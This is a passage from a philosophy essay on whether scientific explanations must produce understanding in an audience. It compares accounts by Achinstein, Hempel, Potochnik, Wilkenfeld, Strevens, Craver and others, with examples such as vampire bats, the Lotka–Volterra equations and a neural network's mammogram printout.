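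The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear how an illocutionary act could produce knowledge, since listeners often end up with mere beliefs. This would be a serious problem if explaining required producing knowledge. But people can intend results that their words alone do not guarantee, so the objection doesn't show that Achinstein's conditions for explaining are wrong.

Achinstein does not hold the constitutive claim, because his definition requires only that the explainer aim to produce understanding. Incorrect explanations are the clearest evidence of this. Jon's incorrect lecture about black holes is an explanation on Achinstein's account, but it cannot give anyone understanding as Achinstein defines it, because nobody can know that a false answer is correct.

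Achinstein's treatment of good explanations comes closest to the quality claim. A correct explanation that its audience cannot follow is still correct, but it is not a good one to give that audience. He does not require the audience to actually understand, however. Jon's well-pitched lecture could be a good explanation even though nobody listened, because it would have enabled the students to understand. The success claim fits the act of explaining better than its product, because an explainer whose audience does not understand has failed to do what he set out to do, however good his text is.

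### Does Hempel's distinction survive?

Achinstein (1985), in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, complains that critics and defenders of the standard models do not always make clear what they mean by calling explanation "pragmatic". The definition he adopts starts from a distinction Hempel drew. "This account explains the tides to Ann" may be true when the same sentence about Bob is false, whereas "This account explains the tides" mentions no one. Hempel thought science needed explanations of the second, non-pragmatic kind.

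Achinstein calls a sentence about explanation pragmatic if it refers to an explainer or audience, or if stating its truth conditions requires referring to one. By this test, van Fraassen's theory is not pragmatic. Once context has settled the contrast class and the relevance relation, one can state the conditions for a direct answer by referring only to propositions and relations between them. Achinstein's own theory is pragmatic because an explanation contains a type of explaining act, which he defines by what an explainer does.

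He then distinguishes strongly pragmatic sentences, whose truth can change with the person who gives or receives the explanation, from weakly pragmatic ones, whose truth cannot. "This is a good explanation of the power cut" is strongly pragmatic, since it can be true for the electrician and false for the child. *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* supports this part of the theory with Ernest Rutherford's 1911 subatomic explanation of the results of his scattering experiments.

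Garzón Rodríguez objects to the weak category. Hempel could grant that every explanation is addressed to somebody, and that its truth conditions therefore refer to people. But if replacing those people never changes whether the sentence is true, Hempel can still call the sentence non-pragmatic, and his distinction remains under new names.

The objection succeeds against any suggestion that Achinstein has made explanation in general relative to an audience. Whether the moon's gravity explains the tides does not depend on whether the audience is a physicist or a child. But a concept can depend on what people do without applying differently for each person. Something is a key only because people use such things to open locks, yet whether this key fits this lock doesn't depend on who turns it. Achinstein could similarly say that something is an explanation only because people engage in acts of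 explaining, though whether it explains a particular fact doesn't depend on who hears it.

The example of John does not seem to show that explanations are like keys in this way. His wife meant to criticise him, but a visitor who overheard her could still learn exactly what the doctor's listeners learned about why he was ill. What made John ill, which is the part Hempel wanted a theory of, does not depend on what she was doing with the sentence. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* Hempel says that his models do not cover explaining how to bake a Sacher torte, and Skow (2018) likewise argues that theories of explanation are meant to describe what an answer to a why-question is, not what it takes to give one in an act of explaining. On the narrower question of what such an answer is, Achinstein's argument does not undermine Hempel's distinction.

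### Understanding as a norm

Later writers on speech acts have treated understanding as part of the rules for explaining properly, not as part of the definition of explaining. Someone can break such a rule and still be explaining, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Timothy Williamson proposed a rule of this kind for assertion, that one must assert only what one knows. Someone who breaks it has still made an assertion.

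Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation* (2015), proposes that an explanation should express understanding. His evidence is mostly conversational. It sounds absurd to say "I don't understand why the fire started, but I can explain why it started." "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" is a good reason for declining to explain. Asking "You understand why it happened?" can challenge someone's authority to explain, and "But you don't understand why it happened" rejects it. He also derives the norm from three premises: people should assert only what they know, explanations consist of assertions that answer questions such as "why?" and "how?", and understanding is knowing the answers.

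This evidence concerns the explainer's own understanding. It gives no reason to think that the explainer must produce understanding in anyone else, which was Achinstein's concern. Turri leaves open whether the norm allows exceptions, whether breaking it makes an explanation impermissible or only poor, and whether it is part of what makes something an act of explaining.

Gaszczyk instead proposes the norm that one should explain something only in a way that puts the audience in a position to understand it. He tests the rival proposals on two teachers. Stella, a creationist, lectures on evolution accurately and clearly because she thinks it is her duty, and her students come to understand it. Monica teaches primary-school pupils Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. She knows the model is false but thinks a more accurate one would only confuse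 them. Both women violate Turri's norm, since Stella does not believe what she says about how species arose and Monica knows that her account is untrue, but Gaszczyk thinks both explain properly.

Achinstein's theory has more trouble with these cases than Gaszczyk's comparison suggests. Gaszczyk presents it as a norm that the speaker must intend to produce understanding, which Stella satisfies, and mentions only in a note that Achinstein also requires the speaker to believe the answer is correct. Under that requirement, neither Stella nor Monica is explaining, which is hard to accept, since both are competent teachers in the middle of a lesson. Achinstein would do better to require only that the speaker think the answer good enough for the audience's purpose.

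Loosening the condition raises the question of which falsehoods are acceptable. Gaszczyk answers that understanding can include false statements but must still be grounded in facts, for example by leading to correct predictions and useful applications. Newton's theory of gravity meets this requirement even though physicists have replaced it, but creationism does not.

The norm requires the explainer to put people in a position to understand, so a teacher does not break it if her pupils are secretly wearing headphones. An act that breaks the norm is still an explanation, though a defective one, which makes Gaszczyk's view a version of the success claim. He is not entirely consistent about this. He says that telling someone to watch a talk about evolution is not explaining evolution, because the advice itself does not put them in a position to understand. But if people can break the norm and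 still be explaining, that failure cannot be the reason the advice is not an explanation.

Gaszczyk's norm implies that the engineer who sends the printout in good faith has explained the output badly, because the doctor is no better placed to understand it than before. Under Turri's norm, the engineer would be at fault only if he could not understand the output himself.

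## Potochnik and later accounts of explanation as communication

Gaszczyk and Turri ask what a person must do to explain something properly. In *Scientific Explanation* (2016), Potochnik argues that the explanation itself must depict what is responsible for the explanandum and be able to create human understanding. An engineer who told the doctor a simple, false story about the mammogram network would not depict what was responsible for the output. The printout of weights records what was responsible, but it may be unable to create understanding in anyone.

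Few philosophers deny that people have to fit their explanations to their listeners, but many deny that this matters to the theory of explanation. Michael Strevens, who holds that a set of causal facts explains an event, compares philosophers of explanation to astronomers, who study how the atmosphere distorts starlight only to see the stars more clearly. The comparison implies that communication can obscure an explanation but not change it. Potochnik thinks the comparison fails because the audience's interests help determine which facts are the explanation.

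### Why do vampire bats share blood?

After a night's hunting, vampire bats that have fed regurgitate some blood for those that have not. This behaviour depends on many factors, so anyone who explains it has to choose among them. The choice depends partly on how they describe the explanandum. An explanation of why bats share food concerns the evolution of cooperation, while an explanation of why they regurgitate blood concerns anatomy. The contrast class matters too, since what led bats to share food rather than keep it all may differ from what led them to share with some bats rather than all.

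Strevens could accept all of this and say that once the audience has chosen a question, the answer depends only on the world. Potochnik therefore needs a case where the explanation changes even though the question doesn't. She imagines biologists with different interests asking why vampire bats share food selectively rather than not at all.

Some biologists want to know what natural selection contributed to blood sharing among vampire bats. Gerald Wilkinson proposed in 1984 that bats do better if they share blood and receive it in return, because a bat that fails to feed runs a high risk of starving. Biologists usually set out the advantages and disadvantages of sharing in a detailed mathematical model, and say only that offspring somehow acquire the trait. Others want to know how the trait passes through the population. Perhaps sharers carry different genes, or young bats learn from the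 sharers that raise them. Potochnik doesn't know which is right, but either account would describe transmission in detail and reduce natural selection to a single number for the size of the advantage. She says that an answer to one of these questions is a "non-explanation" for biologists interested in the other.

The philosopher David Lewis would reply that both groups want parts of one whole explanation, the complete truth about the causal history of the behaviour. Potochnik answers that combining the two accounts would make a worse explanation for either group, because it would be longer and would misrepresent what depends on what. Biologists who asked about selection and received pages of genetics would wrongly conclude that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit the trait. If Lewis means only that scientists draw their explanations from the whole, she objects that it gives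 them no guidance about which parts to choose.

Potochnik defers a full defence of this argument, which needs one in two places. First, "How did sharing spread?" looks like a different explanandum from "Why do bats share at all?", although she insists that the biologists' interests concern the causes and not the event. Second, the false impression arises only because readers expect an author to include nothing irrelevant. Adding a sentence to say that the advantage is the same however bats inherit the trait would correct it without removing any facts. The example therefore shows that writing a good explanatory text requires knowing what its readers want to understand, but not that the facts in Lewis's longer account fail to explain.

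### Leaving out causes that matter

Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding* (2011), had already argued against Strevens that omitting real causes can improve an explanation. Strevens agrees that an explanation should omit whatever made no difference to the event, but he requires that when a general description covers many physical processes, those processes resemble one another at the level of fundamental physics. He thinks the best explanations meet this requirement without taking any background for granted. Strevens calls such background a framework. If someone asks why a man survived, given that he had swallowed poison, and the answer is that he drank an antidote, the poisoning is the framework. Strevens considers explanations with frameworks useful but inferior.

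Their main example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the model consists of two equations for how fast each number changes:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Prey multiply at rate a, and predators eat them in proportion to encounters between the two, xy. Predators multiply through the same encounters and die off at rate d. When prey are plentiful, the predators increase until they have eaten so many prey that they begin to starve and the prey recover. The equations can describe lynxes hunting hares or ladybirds eating greenfly, which have little in common physically. Strevens therefore thinks a better explanation would also specify how predation works in each community.

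Potochnik replies that the equations are illuminating because they leave this out. They reveal a causal pattern, a regularity in how some factors affect others that can hold across systems with very different details. She adds that biologists constantly use terms such as "fitness" and "camouflage", which apply to physically dissimilar things, and seldom try to eliminate them. Strevens could say they do this for convenience. But he says that the explanations scientists regard as adequate are the most important evidence about explanatory practice, so he can't easily dismiss the many that use such terms.

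Strevens and Potochnik also disagree about whether the pull of the other planets contributes to our understanding of Mars's orbit. Strevens allows an explanation of the orbit to omit this pull for the sake of generality, and says the omitted pull contributes nothing. Potochnik thinks that depends on what people want to know. If they ask why Mars has exactly this orbit, given the sun's pull, the answer is the pull of the other planets.

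The Lotka–Volterra equations also contain idealisations, assumptions that scientists know to be false. They assume that prey would multiply for ever without predators and that the predators' appetite has no limit. Strevens thinks idealisations should stand in only for factors that made no difference. Potochnik argues in *Eight Other Questions about Explanation* that scientists may also idealise important causes to signal that their interests lie elsewhere. Such an explanation can still depict what is responsible for the explanandum, provided that the pattern is real and the false assumptions concern something else. She accepts that it may be a poor basis for prediction.

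### Which humans must be able to understand?

Van Fraassen could accept much of what Potochnik says about bats and predators, since it concerns the audience's interests rather than its abilities. Her demand for human understanding needs a further premise, that explanations are how people come to understand things. Potochnik points out that philosophers who accept this premise often ignore it when they say what an explanation is. Hempel says that explanations enable us to understand, but the deductions from laws that he counts as explanations may not do so. Strevens defines understanding as what people get by grasping a true explanation, but he thinks a full explanation describes the mechanism in terms of fundamental physics.

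Potochnik also uses Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the present state of the universe and all its laws and can calculate everything else. Heather Douglas argued that explanations are valuable because people, unlike the demon, have finite minds and need help to organise a complex world. Potochnik infers that the explanations worth having are those that people formulate for human audiences. An opponent could accept this claim about value and still reject her condition, just as someone could agree that maps are valuable because people can read them and still count a map with labels in a forgotten script as a map.

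Potochnik's wording of the condition varies. She writes that explanations "must be able to create human understanding" and, later, that they "must generate" it. She also says there is no explanation unless something is "at least potentially" explained. The weaker wording is more plausible, given the case of Jon's inattentive students. On that reading, she holds the constitutive claim in the form that an explanation must be able to produce understanding.

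Potochnik is less clear about which humans she means. Some passages concern human cognition in general, others explanations for "specific human audiences". In science, she says, the audience's influence comes mostly through a research programme's choice of phenomena, hypotheses and methods. If the programme's members are the relevant humans, a paper on bats can be an explanation even if only a few hundred biologists can follow it. Similarly, an account of the mammogram network could be an explanation for engineers but not for the doctor.

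On every reading, an account that no human could understand is not an explanation, however accurate it is. Someone might still write a more selective account of the causes the printout records, one that people could understand. Potochnik does not say whether it would be enough for people to understand an account only after ten years of training or with the help of software.

### Explanations as whatever produces understanding

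Potochnik sets two conditions, but Wilkenfeld's definition in *Functional Explaining* (2014) relies on understanding alone. In his view, explanations are whatever brings about understanding, in the right circumstances and in the right way. This defines an explanation by its function, so a deduction, a causal history or a diagram can qualify if it produces understanding in that way. Among these accounts, his is the clearest statement of the constitutive claim.

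Wilkenfeld begins with successful acts of explaining, which must produce or improve understanding. Content is an explanation if someone could use it in such an act. When Jon lectures to his daydreaming students, he performs an explaining act on Achinstein's account but not on Wilkenfeld's. Wilkenfeld still counts the content of the lecture as an explanation. He says an attempt can fail because the audience has conflicting beliefs, the explanation requires too much computation, or someone is shooting the audience in the head.

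This definition would be circular if understanding something just meant having an explanation of it. If understanding were only a feeling, any comforting story could be an explanation. Wilkenfeld says philosophers have only recently had theories of understanding good enough to avoid reducing explanation to a feeling. He analyses understanding as an ability to manipulate a representation of the thing understood. His definition does not separately require an explanation to depict what is responsible for the thing explained, so any requirement of truth must come mainly from the theory of understanding.

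The definition is attractive partly because it applies to mathematics, where there are no causes to cite. In *Functional explanation in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2019) point out that mathematicians often call some proofs explanatory and others not, but that no philosophical account of the difference has won wide acceptance. They explore Wilkenfeld's proposal using a basic model of human cognition. One can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs of 101, or 5,050. One can also prove the general formula by checking it for 1 and showing that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Both proofs are valid, but many people feel that only the pairing shows why the answer is right. On Wilkenfeld's view, the difference would lie in what the proofs do for their readers.

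Wilkenfeld admits that his notion of explanation is permissive, since some explanations will be useful only in very narrow contexts. If the "right circumstances" include a reader with unlimited memory and patience, the printout is probably one of these explanations. Potochnik excludes that reader by requiring that the understanding be human.

*A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton 2004) had earlier defined a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. Walton drew on work on expert systems, which are programs that answer questions using specialists' knowledge. Some of these programs give a "trace explanation", a list of the inferences that led to the conclusion, which may not help a user who lacks that knowledge. To give a "deep explanation", the program must also take account of what the user already knows. Walton still calls a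 trace an explanation when it fails to help, so his view is closer to the success claim than to Wilkenfeld's. The printout is also a trace, but of arithmetic instead of inferences.

### A model of speaker and listener

None of these accounts gives a way to calculate how much an explanation helps its audience. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard propose one in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They adapt the rational speech act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's choice of words. Their model has five steps.

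1. The listener knows that the explanandum is true but not which of several causal situations is the actual one. He gives each a probability.
2. "E because C" is true only in situations where C is a cause of E. A literal listener who hears it rules out the other situations and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.
3. The listener has a decision to make, and each possible action has a reward that depends on the actual situation.
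4. The speaker knows the actual situation. She chooses the answer that would lead a literal listener to the highest reward, after subtracting the cost of producing and processing the answer.
5. A pragmatic listener knows that speakers choose in this way. He also draws conclusions from what the speaker could have said but did not.

The goodness of an explanation m in the actual situation w is the reward the pragmatic listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward he could have expected without it:

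Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a, w)

Here R(a, w) is the reward for action a, π(a | m) is the probability that he chooses a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability that he would have chosen a without hearing m. A negative result means the speaker would have done better to say nothing.

In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and thinks it as likely as not that this matters too. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross. He will apologise for being late in any case, but he has to decide whether to mention the birthday.

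| Bob's apology | Charlie is cross only about the lateness | Charlie is cross about both |
|---|---|---|
| For the lateness only | 1 | −1 |
| For both | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Charlie is cross only about the lateness, and Alice has time to say either "because you were late" or "because you forgot the birthday". Without an answer, Bob has no reason to prefer either apology, and if he picks at random, his expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. "Because you were late" would not help a literal listener, since it is true in both situations. But a pragmatic Bob reasons that if the birthday mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, because that answer would have told him to apologise for both. He therefore apologises only for the lateness, for a reward of 1. If both of them reason perfectly, the goodness of Alice's answer is 1 − 0 = 1, although she named a cause he already knew.

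The speaker often does not know what the listener will do with an answer. The authors model these cases as a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point if the change would alter whether the explanandum occurs. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a fire requires both thatch and drought. The two are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 for thatch and 0.8 for drought. Changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so its expected score is 0.8, while changing the weather has an expected score of only 0.2. The speaker should therefore cite the thatch, the rarer cause. If either factor were enough for a fire, the scores would be reversed and she should cite the drought. Psychologists have found that people choose causes according to this pattern.

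The authors derive five virtues from this one definition that philosophers had usually listed separately. Good explanations serve the listener's interests and fit what the listener already knows. They cite relationships that hold across a range of background conditions, avoid needless length and difficulty, and are neither too specific nor too general. For example, if a pigeon pecks at anything red, "because the target is red" is a better explanation than "because the target is scarlet", because a pragmatic listener who heard "scarlet" would wrongly conclude that the pigeon ignores crimson.

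Harding and colleagues think the physician, barrister, carriage-builder and planner in Hanson's road accident all cite parts of one causal model, and that which part is most useful depends on the decision the listener has to make. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help. Harding and colleagues do not follow van Fraassen in saying that the explanatory relation itself changes with context.

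In the bat case, this implies that both groups of biologists have a true explanation, though each finds a different one useful. The model can also accommodate Potochnik's worry about surplus detail, because a pragmatic listener may take a mention of genetics as a sign that genetics matters to his question. But he would then be drawing a false conclusion from a true statement, so the longer account would be worse but still true.

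The model is less informative about audiences that cannot follow an explanation, because it assumes that the listener interprets every message correctly, however difficult. Difficulty counts against a message when the speaker chooses what to say, but not in the definition of goodness. A very long answer could therefore score well for the doctor even if she could not follow it. The authors say the model could be changed to let listeners misinterpret messages, which would deal with this problem. As it stands, the account is close to the quality claim, but it measures how useful the information is to someone who can take it in, which is not quite the same as understanding.

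### Do a discipline's goals affect what explains?

Harding and colleagues keep the explanatory relation fixed and let usefulness vary. Wayne, in the PhilSci-Archive preprint *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, argues that whether something is an explanation at all can depend on how well it serves a discipline's other aims, such as prediction, intervention and understanding. On this view, which he calls constrained contextualism, communities that share a theory can have different and equally legitimate standards for explanation.

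One of Wayne's examples is the gravitational waves that two black holes emit as they spiral together. Physicists can calculate the waves by approximating Einstein's equations or by borrowing methods from quantum field theory, whose models contain things that are physically impossible under general relativity. Wayne used to think that only the approximations explain the waves. He now thinks the borrowed models can too, because similar methods work in many fields and help physicists understand how the systems behave. To avoid accepting just any explanation, he requires that explanations be consistent with the formalism and empirical content of the relevant theory, and that they demonstrably serve an established epistemic aim. It is hard to see how models that are impossible under general relativity meet the first requirement, unless matching the theory's predictions is enough.

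Potochnik's work on the aims of science poses a problem for Wayne's view. He needs cases in which the features that make something explanatory also advance another aim, and he reads her as saying that such cases occur rarely if ever. He replies that how often they occur is an empirical question and that the evidence counts against her. James Woodward has described many cases in which the same causal knowledge lets scientists explain, predict and intervene. Archimedes' principle says that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. The principle explains why things float, and an engineer can also use it to work out what would happen if a hull displaced twice as much water. Wayne adds that his view applies only where aims align, so he need not show that they usually do.

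This is a good answer to the claim that aims almost never align. Wayne quotes Potochnik's unqualified statement that accurate prediction "is achieved by tools poorly suited to explain", but he also quotes her general claim about aims, which is only that success with one "often" inhibits success with others. The examples also don't address her reason for thinking that explanation and prediction conflict. In *Eight Other Questions about Explanation*, Potochnik grants that the dependencies that explain an event presumably also help predict it, but her claim is about the explanations scientists actually formulate. To predict how many lynxes will live in a valley next year, ecologists may need to know about disease, weather and other prey, which the Lotka–Volterra equations omit to make the pattern clear. Woodward's cases concern the underlying causal knowledge, so he and Potochnik can both be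 right.

Wayne's reply also does not rebut Potochnik's argument about the bats, and he agrees with its conclusion that a fully specified question does not always settle what the explanation is. But he treats understanding as one aim among several, whereas Potochnik holds that every explanation must be able to create it. On his view, a discipline concerned mainly with control might therefore accept an explanation that gave people very little understanding.

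## The case that explanation does not depend on an audience

Potochnik, Wilkenfeld and Wayne hold that whether something is an explanation depends partly on people's abilities or aims. Their opponents agree that an accurate lecture can be useless to the people in the room, but deny that this affects what an explanation is. They defend this position by comparing explanation with proof, by treating explanations as things in the world, and by arguing that understanding means grasping explanations.

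### Explanation and proof

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, accepts that an account can explain a fact to one person and not to another, and notes that people use the word "proof" the same way. An argument about triangles may satisfy a beginner but not a mathematician, whose own proof may mean nothing to the beginner. Psychologists can study these differences, as Jean Piaget did by investigating what children of different ages accept as proof.

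Mathematics needs a concept of proof that does not refer to any person. Logicians supply it by writing axioms and rules of inference in a formal language. A proof is then a series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so whether a series is a proof does not depend on who reads it. Hempel wants his models to supply a similar concept of scientific explanation, because the evidence for a scientific law does not depend on who tests it.

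The comparison also lets Hempel answer critics who complain that scientists seldom write their explanations as deductions. Mathematicians seldom write out formal proofs either, because they leave out steps their readers can supply. Hempel describes a man who was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man only needed to hear that the television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. For Hempel, the logic of the explanation includes the laws that connect the warm television with the cold house, whether or not the man needed to hear them. On this view, the engineer's printout resembles a proof with every step written out, and the doctor's inability to follow it is no more an objection than the beginner's trouble with the mathematician's proof.

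The analogy with proof shows that a word people use relative to an audience can have a strict sense that doesn't mention one. But logicians can state the standard for a formal proof, and a computer can apply it. Hempel's standard for explanation lets a flagpole's shadow explain its height, and lets arsenic explain the death of a man who ate it but was killed by a bus. His statistical model is even less like proof, because it makes an explanation depend on what scientists know at the time. Craver reports that the philosopher Alberto Coffa considered this a serious objection to the model. New information can weaken a statistical explanation, as with the man in the cold lake, but it cannot make a valid proof invalid.

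Proofs and explanations also have different purposes. A proof establishes that a theorem is true, whether or not it enlightens anyone. People who ask for an explanation usually already know that what they want explained is true. The closest mathematical counterpart to an explanation is therefore a proof that shows why a theorem holds, like the pairing proof for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. A pragmatist can agree with Hempel that a proof's validity needs no audience and still hold, with Wilkenfeld, that some proofs are explanatory because of what they do for their readers.

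Friedman (1974) objected that requiring a deduction does not account for how an explanation makes the world more intelligible. He proposed that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as ultimate. Newton's laws, for instance, yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion as well as the tides and the fall of a stone, so anyone who accepts Newton's laws needs fewer separate assumptions. That number does not depend on whether she finds the mathematics easy, so Friedman's account ties explanation to understanding without tying it to any particular audience.

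### Explanations that nobody has found

Hempel's explanations are arguments, which somebody has to formulate. Salmon rejected even this link with people. In 1976, many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at nearly the same time. Salmon writes in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that no satisfactory explanation was available until investigators had identified the Legionella bacillus and located its source. But on the ontic conception, which he endorses, the bacillus was already the explanation while they were looking for it. He credits the view to Coffa, for whom explanations exist "whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them" and the statements that people call explanations only report them.

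Salmon's main argument is that having grounds to expect an event is different from having an explanation of it. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it does not explain the storm because it does not cause it. Conversely, physicists can explain an atom's decay by the statistical law that governs it, even if the decay was very improbable. These cases are a problem for Hempel, who said that an explanation shows an event was to be expected. They are less of a problem for the pragmatists, few of whom equate understanding with expectation. Salmon was also more tolerant than the ontic conception suggests. He thought that explanations could legitimately increase understanding by revealing hidden mechanisms, by organising knowledge under fewer assumptions or by answering a why-question.

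Craver distinguishes explanations in the world from the texts that describe them, and he supports the ontic conception by examining how such texts fail. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations accurately describe how a nerve cell's membrane lets sodium and potassium through at different voltages, but Hodgkin and Huxley acknowledged that the equations did not explain why the membrane changes in this way. To explain that, scientists had to discover channels in the membrane that open and close. A model can also predict one neuron's activity from another's when neither affects the other and a third neuron drives both. An account of a smoker's lung cancer can mention her yellow fingers, which are irrelevant to the disease. All of these texts could be true, and a reader might find any of them satisfying. Craver argues that one can say what is wrong with them only by referring to the causes and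 mechanisms at work.

Craver's standard also counts against the printout. He requires an explanatory text to include all the relevant factors and nothing else, but the printout lists some pixels at the edge of the mammogram that presumably made no difference to its classification. That would be a fault even if the reader could follow the whole printout.

Critics object that the ontic conception describes something other than explanation. They think of explanations as representations that are meant to increase knowledge and can succeed or fail. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, point out that the physical things Craver calls explanations have no such purpose. Craver himself says that explanations in the world are never right or wrong, or good or bad. In that case, calling the flow of ions an explanation seems to add nothing to calling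 it a cause, and nobody in this dispute thinks that a cause needs an audience.

Craver replies that people naturally say things like "some phenomena are too complex for us ever to understand, but they have explanations nonetheless". This is weak evidence, because people also say that an unsolved crossword clue has an answer, and that answer is a word, not a hidden part of the world's causal structure. The remark about complex phenomena may similarly mean that there is a true account nobody will ever give. Craver also notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity of the English "explain", because it contains the idea of making something clear. Fensholt's *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* also opposes basing the ontic conception on how people use the word.

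The case against requiring an audience does not need that argument. Peña and Wright (2023), in *The nature and norms of scientific explanation*, adopt the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's distinction between what explanations are and how they work. One can hold that explanations are texts and that they work by describing causes. Whether a text correctly describes what made the conventioneers ill does not depend on its readers, so there is no need to call a bacterium an explanation.

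But Craver's examples are all texts that leave out the responsible causes or add irrelevant ones, so they do not show that a correct description of the relevant causes is enough for an explanation. Potochnik already requires an explanation to depict what is responsible for the phenomenon it explains. She can therefore agree with Craver about every example and still insist that people must also be able to understand the explanation.

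### A possible circle

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that a person understands why something is so if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as a deduction or a description of a causal process. To grasp the explanation, she must grasp both that the propositions are true and how they fit together.

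Grasping takes more than knowing. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws and learns from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's, but cannot see how. Strevens says that this student doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. The same would be true of a doctor who knows only from the engineer that the weights and pixels produce the output "dense". Strevens left the nature of grasping open in 2013, but in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) he proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. A radiologist grasps breast density in this sense, but may not grasp the property that a node in the ninth layer responds to.

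The explanation must also be correct. Creationists who think a single flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may grasp every part of their story, but Strevens denies that they understand how the canyon formed. He allows that they may understand it in a narrow sense, which requires only that the story would explain the canyon if it were true, but he thinks people almost never use "understand" that way.

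Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view but thinks knowing a correct explanation is enough for understanding. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* quotes Khalifa's thesis that philosophers can replace their ideas about scientific understanding with ideas about knowledge of explanations "without loss".

If either of them is right, there is a problem for anyone who defines explanation as whatever gives understanding. For Strevens's version, the argument runs as follows:

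1. To understand why something is so is to grasp a correct explanation of it.
2. So any definition of this kind of understanding must use the concept of explanation.
3. A definition of explanation is circular if it uses a concept whose own definition needs the concept of explanation.
4. Therefore, any definition of explanation in terms of this kind of understanding is circular.

A pragmatist can accept the conclusion and keep the constitutive claim, because a necessary condition need not be part of a definition. For example, every debt has a creditor, even though a creditor is defined as someone who is owed a debt. Potochnik can therefore say that nothing is an explanation unless people can understand it, provided that she also specifies what else an explanation must be. If she accepts Strevens's definition of understanding, her condition becomes that people must be able to grasp the explanation.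 Strevens could fairly ask why a true account of the causes should stop being an explanation once it is too long for anyone to grasp, but the charge of circularity does not help answer that question.

Wilkenfeld defines explanation in terms of understanding, so he must reject the first premise. He can do this because he defines understanding without mentioning explanation. His earlier analysis defined it as an ability to manipulate a representation. In *Understanding as Compression*, he says that a person understands something when she has a compact representation of it and can use this to generate the information she needs. For example, someone who knows the rule for leap years can work out the length of any February without memorising a table. The printout is much more like the table than the rule, so this definition fits Lillicrap and Kording's complaint that trained networks lack a compact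 description.

This definition is not circular, but it may be too broad. Snell's law is a short formula for how far light bends when it passes from air into water or glass. It compresses a huge number of observations, yet Craver uses it as an example of a law that describes what light does without explaining why. If knowing the formula counts as understanding why light bends, Wilkenfeld's notion of understanding is weaker than the one in dispute. If it doesn't, he needs a further condition, and the obvious one is that the representation must capture what makes light bend. Explanation would then depend partly on the causal facts that Salmon and Craver emphasise.

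### Lipton's cases of understanding without explanation

The philosopher Peter Lipton challenged the first premise with examples. In one, a man plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. He can't put this into words and has to show people the model. Lipton thought an explanation must be something a person can state, so in his view the man has understanding but no explanation. Strevens replies that people can grasp a proposition without being able to express it, and that somebody else could state the explanation the man has grasped.

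Another example is Galileo's argument that heavier objects do not fall faster. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Lipton says that anyone who sees this contradiction understands why acceleration does not depend on mass, although the argument does not include the physical explanation, which comes from general relativity. Strevens replies that the argument relies on the intuition that adding a rope makes no difference to how things fall. If that intuition is part of the correct explanation, he argues, the listener has grasped part of an explanation; if it is not, the listener only seems to understand.

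Lipton's third example is a boxing match. Malloy, much the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Lipton claims that a spectator who knows only about the deal understands why Wilson won. Strevens says this spectator has the wrong explanation, and he seems to be right, because the spectator knows why Wilson would have won anyway but doesn't know about the punch that actually won the fight.

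Galileo's argument is the hardest of the three for Strevens. In his dilemma, Strevens assumes that any insight that isn't part of an explanation must be an illusion, which Lipton denies. Galileo's listener has learned that acceleration could not have depended on mass in the way people supposed, and this is more than an impression. Strevens could reply that the listener knows that this must be so without understanding why, but the two are hard to separate in an argument from impossibility. Khalifa allows for other routes to understanding but thinks we should judge them by how closely they match what a good explanation would provide.

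If even one of Lipton's examples works, the first premise of the circularity argument is false, which helps the pragmatists. But the examples do not support the constitutive claim that explanations must give understanding, because they are meant to show that other things can also give it. They are also a problem for Wilkenfeld, who counts whatever produces understanding in the right way as an explanation. He would probably have to call the orrery an explanation, and then the man who plays with it would not be an example of understanding without explanation. Lipton's description of the case requires a concept of explanation that does not come from understanding, which is what Hempel and Salmon wanted.

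### Is understanding only a feeling?

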